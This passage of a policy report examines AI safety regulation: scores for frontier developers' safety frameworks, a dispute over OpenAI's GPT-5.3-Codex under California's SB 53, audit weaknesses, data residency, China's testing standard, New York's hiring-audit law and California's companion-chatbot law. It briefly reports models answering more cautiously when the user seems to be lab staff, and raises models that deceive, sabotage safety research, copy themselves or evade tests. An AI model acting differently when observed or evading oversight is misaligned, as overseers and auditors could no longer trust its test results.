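Stelling and colleagues, who work for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so a lack of known methods can't fully explain the low scores.

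The developers did best on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did much worse on defining when they would not go ahead. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as drastic as pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could pass with safeguards that don't work.

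A developer can also loosen its thresholds. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on a model's capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model exceeded those limits on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published the next month, no longer included them. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders can't judge that unless a company explains its revisions.

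The study has limits. It scored documents, so a careful company that writes little could score lower than a careless one that writes a lot. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment.

Comparing these scores with the dashboard gives a rough idea of whether better documents go with safer models:

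| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Dashboard safety score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 67.5 |
| Meta | 21% | 33.9 |
| Google | 20% | 50.9 |
| xAI | 16% | 59.6 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No framework | 59.3 |
| Alibaba | No framework | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 31.6 |
| Mistral | No framework | 17.9 |

The same two developers lead on both measures, but the measures are mostly unrelated among the rest. xAI has a weaker framework than Google or Meta but a higher safety score. Z.ai, which had not published a framework by late 2025, also scores higher than Google. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the dashboard tests only how models respond, whereas a framework also covers matters such as protecting models from theft. Still, the table gives little reason to treat a published framework as a substitute for test results.

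### A disputed release

The wording of a framework became a legal question within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

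The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued a "high" cybersecurity rating also called for safeguards against the model itself going wrong, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

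OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card released with the model clarified it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

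OpenAI seems to have handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed the ability was present. It also had no definitive way to measure autonomy, but it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment to conclude that the safeguards weren't needed. That decision may have been right, but OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the results. California's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation, and the allegation remains unproven.

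Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now it also risks a fine. This makes precise promises more valuable to the public and riskier for the company, because a developer can clearly break a numerical limit but can hardly break a promise to act "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

### Evidence or paperwork

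The best case for SB 53 is that it produces information that later laws will need. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early and expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions so that government can check it.

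Singer and colleagues say that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and that it needs to get better at evaluating models. Some of them have ties to the idea they are assessing. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports both the law's approach and this objection. Because OpenAI had published the relevant documents, the Midas Project could compare the company's conduct with its promises, which is the kind of scrutiny the law was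 meant to allow. But an outside group had to raise the problem, and it did so only after the release.

Regulators with more power can still depend on the developers' definitions. Martino Lena gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. In tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting the model's refusals as successes, assuming it could have done the tasks. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report that a similar model is below its threshold, and the two results would look comparable. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office list the judgments of this kind that developers make and require them to explain each one. Developers would still make the choices, so her proposal would make loose thresholds easier to see without making them stricter.

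Outside audits could supply the missing verification, if the auditors know what to look for. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But auditors who work alongside a company's staff may come to like them too much to be critical.

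A model's behavior can also complicate an audit. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but an auditor who tests a model from inside the company could get better results than the public would.

California and Virginia are trying to address some of this. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes two new California measures, one to develop standards for auditors and one to bar unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures could prevent some of the problems with SOC 2 reports, but they can't make up for a vague framework. If an Illinois auditor checks only whether a company did what it promised, the company with the loosest promises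 will pass most easily.

Companies have also kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, according to a study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models against theft. A company can show its users a watermark, but few outsiders would notice weak security.

People who want fewer rules have some good arguments. Critics of SB 1047 may have been right that a mandatory shutdown capability was unworkable, and a threshold fixed in a statute can become outdated within a year. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. But the political campaign for fewer rules has weakened. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a political fund launched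 in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation received no new donations in the quarter before the 2026 midterm elections.

Others want the government to set binding limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Even some developers want more than the current state laws require. According to Fortune, OpenAI said after the Hugging Face incident that California's rules should go beyond reporting.

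Binding limits would stop developers from setting their own thresholds, but the regulator would then need tests good enough to justify blocking a product. To test for hacking, the regulator could give a model a set of computer systems to attack and count the successful break-ins. Loss of control is much harder to test for, because a model that could evade oversight might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

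## How regulation changes what vendors build

Most laws on severe AI harms are too new to have changed many products. Companies have responded to several older, narrower rules by keeping data in particular countries, writing thousands of test questions, publishing audits or blocking some users. The form of a rule affects how much harm it prevents, since requiring a company to store files in Frankfurt is very different from requiring it to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide.

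### Where the data is

One item on the hospital's checklist is whether records stay in the agreed region. This can refer to *storage*, where the files are kept when nobody is using them; *processing*, where a computer runs the model on them; or *legal control*, the power of a court or government to make the company hand them over.

OpenAI offered data storage in Europe before it offered processing there. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), it offered European storage from February 2025 and added nine more countries that October. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* explains that when OpenAI extended storage again in late 2025, regional processing was still available only in the US. European processing followed in January 2026 for some products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare. For nearly a year, a European customer could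 truthfully tell an auditor that its data resided in Europe, although OpenAI hadn't promised to run the model there.

Customers on the ChatGPT Business plan still get only storage in the region they choose. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* adds that data for safety and abuse monitoring stays in the US regardless of that choice. Keeping this data in one place probably makes patterns of misuse easier to spot, so a stricter residency rule, which a privacy officer might want, could weaken a safeguard.

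The location where a vendor stores or processes data does not settle who has legal control over it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider keeps it abroad. Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

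| | What the vendor can promise | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Files stay in the region | The model may run elsewhere, and monitoring data may leave |
| Processing | The model runs in the region | Sign-in and analytics data may leave |
| Legal control | Little, if the vendor is American | Foreign courts may still be able to demand the data |

Regional hosting can make it easier for a patient to complain to a local regulator, and harder for some foreign governments to obtain the records. It does little against theft, because a hacker can attack a server in Frankfurt from anywhere. The residency question addressed none of the eight harms in the earlier table, partly because the table left out surveillance by foreign governments, which matters a great deal to some patients.

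HIPAA requires American hospitals to sign a contract, known as a *business associate agreement*, with any vendor that handles patient records, though it doesn't require them to keep the records in the US. The vendor must limit how it uses the records, protect them, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the records if feasible. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sign these contracts for some products but not others, which gives a hospital a good reason to stop staff from pasting records into a free chatbot. The contract reduces the risk that a vendor will reuse records or keep quiet about a breach, but it doesn't require the vendor to measure how often its product's summaries give the wrong dose.

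Vendors also offer to delete prompts and replies early. This leaves less for a thief to steal, but it can destroy the evidence a hospital needs to investigate a wrong summary. A hospital that asks for early deletion should keep its own copy of what the assistant read and wrote.

Regional processing can also limit which model a customer gets. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that customers who wanted processing in the United Arab Emirates could use only GPT-5.2, without the newer GPT-5.6 models or several features, such as internal search. Suppose the older model made serious errors in 1.5% of summaries and the newer one in 1%. By choosing local processing, a hospital that produces 5,000 summaries a week would get 25 more summaries with serious errors. These rates are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones before choosing.

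### China's numerical standard

China has gone much further in defining safety numerically. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard that took effect that November. It closely follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the government's technical committee on cybersecurity. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, but developers can't easily ignore it. Chinese regulators require filings for many public AI services, and the 2024 document included an instruction for developers to submit a safety assessment when they filed.

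Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. They also set minimum sizes for a library of banned keywords and a bank of test questions:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | None | 100 |
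| Violations of other people's rights, including health and privacy | 7 | None | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | None | 40 |
| Developer's choice | – | 7,500 | 870 |
| Total | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The Chinese government built its checklist of 31 risks largely around political content and discrimination. Only two of the risks, privacy and personal information, are mainly about data protection, so a legal definition of safety doesn't have to centre on personal data.

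A developer first samples each source of training data and rejects any with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. Then it filters the remaining data, and reviewers check at least 4,000 items by hand, at least 96% of which must be clean. The developer also trains the model to give safer answers.

For the main test, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does. The developer also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. Because of the 5% limit, a model that refused everything would fail. This is a sensible precaution that many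 safety tests lack.

A random draw of 1,000 questions is large enough to be useful, since a model that gave acceptable answers to only 88% of such questions would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90%. The weakness is that the developer writes the questions and can also train the model on a bank of risky questions, and the standard doesn't require it to keep the test and training questions separate. Under the 2024 version, a company could carry out the whole assessment itself if the people responsible signed the report.

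A model can also meet the 90% average while failing completely in one area. If a developer includes only the 40 required questions on inaccurate and unhelpful answers, a model can fail all of them and lose just two percentage points. A chatbot that gives wrong doses could therefore pass. The standard does require developers to reduce errors and to protect users of medical services in a way that fits the risk, but it sets no numerical target for either duty. A developer preparing for an assessment will probably pay more attention to the duties that have numerical targets.

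In 2024, TC260 told developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no test for any of these. The 2025 standard keeps all the thresholds for content but drops this warning. Chinese authorities discuss such dangers in other documents, so they haven't necessarily lost interest. But a developer who works only from the standard would no longer read about them.

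The 2024 version also let a company use a different safeguard if it could prove that the safeguard worked equally well. The 2025 version has no such clause, which makes it more of a checklist, but it lets companies choose when to suspend users. The 2024 version set the limit at three banned inputs in a row or five in a day.

Several companies that the standard applies to, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, helped draft it. They know what is technically possible, but they had a reason to prefer tests they could pass. Three Chinese developers had very different safety scores on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard of severe risks. If all three meet the standard, companies can comply with it and still differ widely on dangers it doesn't measure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, doubts that China can enforce the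 stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark for the audit and leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The *impact ratio* for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the ratio.

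The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one whose hiring manual weights the score above every other criterion would need an audit.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Even among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, the share with audits was only 5%.

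The 95% of employers without a visible report did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such tools, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have hidden its report too well for a student to find in half an hour. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of 26 companies that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

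The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. That can be rational, because the city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

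Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it looks, because the reports in that study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

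Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied similarly extreme assumptions to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator.

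Enforcement was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and is paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions.

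The New York law created a market for auditors, and at least 11 firms had produced audits by late 2024. But nearly every audit covered only the sex and race categories the law requires, so an employer could have a clean audit of a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of the audit company Eticas.ai, describes how the company adapted its broader bias-testing framework to the law's requirements. The company could still sell the broader tests, but an employer who wants only to comply has little reason to buy them.

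### Companion chatbots in California

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, prohibits companies from letting companion chatbots talk to users without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

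The law covers only part of how this harm develops, because it applies mostly once a user is in crisis. An earlier draft also addressed how users become dependent in the first place. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Another analysis for the California Legislature describes a requirement for regular outside audits with published summaries. The final law includes neither requirement.

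Some product changes came before the law. In October 2024, months before legislators introduced SB 243, the popular companion app Character.AI announced that it would show a suicide hotline to users who typed certain phrases. A mother had just sued the company over her son's death. OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

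The largest change came 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. SB 243 didn't require the company to give up these users. A hotline message and a reminder every three hours would have met much of what the law required.

The ban's effectiveness depends on the age check, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how that check would work. In an app with 100,000 users, 10,000 of them minors, a check that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 1,000 children and shut out 4,500 adults. Those adults might then have to upload identity documents, so protecting children can mean collecting more of the personal data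 that privacy law is meant to limit. The ban also gives no extra protection to lonely adults who pass the check.

LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that a California children's safety bill, which would amend SB 243, passed the Assembly on 31 August 2026 and went back to the Senate.

### Law, lawsuits and customers

A product change that follows a law may have had other causes. Timing gives some indication:

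| Change | Timing | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers storage in Europe | Almost seven years after the GDPR took effect | Customers' own policies, competition |
| Chinese developers build keyword lists and question banks | Expected as part of filing a public service | Older censorship rules |
| Employers publish bias audits in New York | Researchers found 19 reports within a month of the law taking effect | Marketing by tool vendors |
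| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | After the governor signed SB 243, before it took effect | Lawsuits, publicity, pressure from other lawmakers |

The New York audits are the clearest example of a law's effect. Employers had little reason to publish such figures before, and the reports often cite the law by name. But an employer can publish an audit without using a fairer tool, and neither study of the audits could show whether discrimination fell.

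The GDPR affects data residency less directly, and seems to do so through customers' questionnaires. It lets companies transfer data out of Europe with suitable safeguards, but many customers probably ask for local hosting because it is easier to defend to a regulator or a board than a legal argument about transfers. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* presents the feature as a way to meet "internal policies or regulatory obligations", and its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* promotes it alongside certificates, including SOC 2.

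The lawsuits seem to be a stronger cause of Character.AI's ban on children talking to its chatbots than SB 243. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cites both lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. But the company went well beyond the new law and didn't confine the ban to California. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the same starting date for the ban in Australia. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one version for the whole world may have been simpler to build.

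Lawsuits are also a form of legal pressure. The families relied largely on general duties, such as negligence, which don't specify which features a company must build. A company facing such a claim has to consider what might hurt the next user, because a jury could find it liable even if it had met every listed requirement. That may be why the response was so drastic. But the response came only after children had died, whereas a statute can set minimum requirements in advance.

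### Thresholds and withdrawn features

Legislators often exempt small companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million compliance programme costs 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies in full, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. The exemption makes sense for dangers that only very expensive models pose. It would make less sense for companion chatbots, because a start-up can rent a good model and build an app that people become attached to. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has no revenue threshold.

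Companies sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. The same could happen with AI laws that use a $500 million revenue threshold, though probably not among the leading developers, which earn far more. A researcher could check by counting AI companies with revenue just under the threshold before and after a law takes effect.

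Revenue is hard to disguise, but an employer can avoid Local Law 144 by giving the tool's score slightly less weight, or by saying that it does. Legislators who want a threshold that is hard to evade should therefore base it on something a company can't change by rewriting a manual.

Companies can also avoid a rule by not using or releasing a product where it applies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that could process images, citing the region's "unpredictable" regulation. Such statements can be partly bargaining, and some regional gaps have technical causes. The missing features in the UAE, for instance, might be due as much to a shortage of local hardware as to any legal rule.

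Withdrawing a product can help or harm the public. New York applicants are better off without the employer's tool if it was more biased than the managers who replaced it, and worse off if it was fairer. Applicants can't tell which is true because the law doesn't require anyone to measure bias in human decisions.

### Whether compliance displaces other safety work

A law's effect on a vendor's other safety work depends on how many people the vendor hires because of the law and how much of the compliance work the vendor would have done anyway. Suppose a vendor has five safety engineers. A new law creates enough work for three people, and the vendor hires two more. Half of one person's compliance work, such as building a test system, is work the team would have done anyway. The vendor then has the equivalent of 5 + 2 − 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 people for other safety work, half a person fewer than before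 the law. If it had hired three people, it would have had 5.5, half a person more than before.

Developers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation, but the four kinds of rule differ in how much of the work can be reused. Regional hosting requires servers and engineers but does almost nothing to help a company find wrong doses. It can pay for itself by attracting customers who couldn't otherwise buy the product, but the company may spend that income on anything.

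China's standard requires question banks that developers update every month, staff who monitor the service, and new tests after important model updates. A team that has these in place could add 500 questions about drug doses with little extra work. But those questions could lower the model's score on the official test, so whether the team adds them depends on whether someone wants to know how the model answers them.

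The New York law has a more worrying effect, because it can put employers that test their tools at a disadvantage. An employer that tests its tool and finds bias has created evidence against itself, while one that decides the law doesn't apply has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "deliberate ignorance". Even if compliance takes little staff time, the law discourages the analysis it was meant to produce, just as fines do for power companies that report their own weaknesses.

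SB 243 could draw effort away from other safety work or support it. A company might assign its few user wellbeing specialists to the suicide protocol and leave gradual dependence for later. But the law requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. To count those referrals, a company needs a system for detecting users in distress, and the same system could help it find out which conversations came before the crisis.

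Customers can also influence the balance. Hospitals and other large buyers got regional processing partly by asking for it, and a hospital can request dose-error rates in the same questionnaire.
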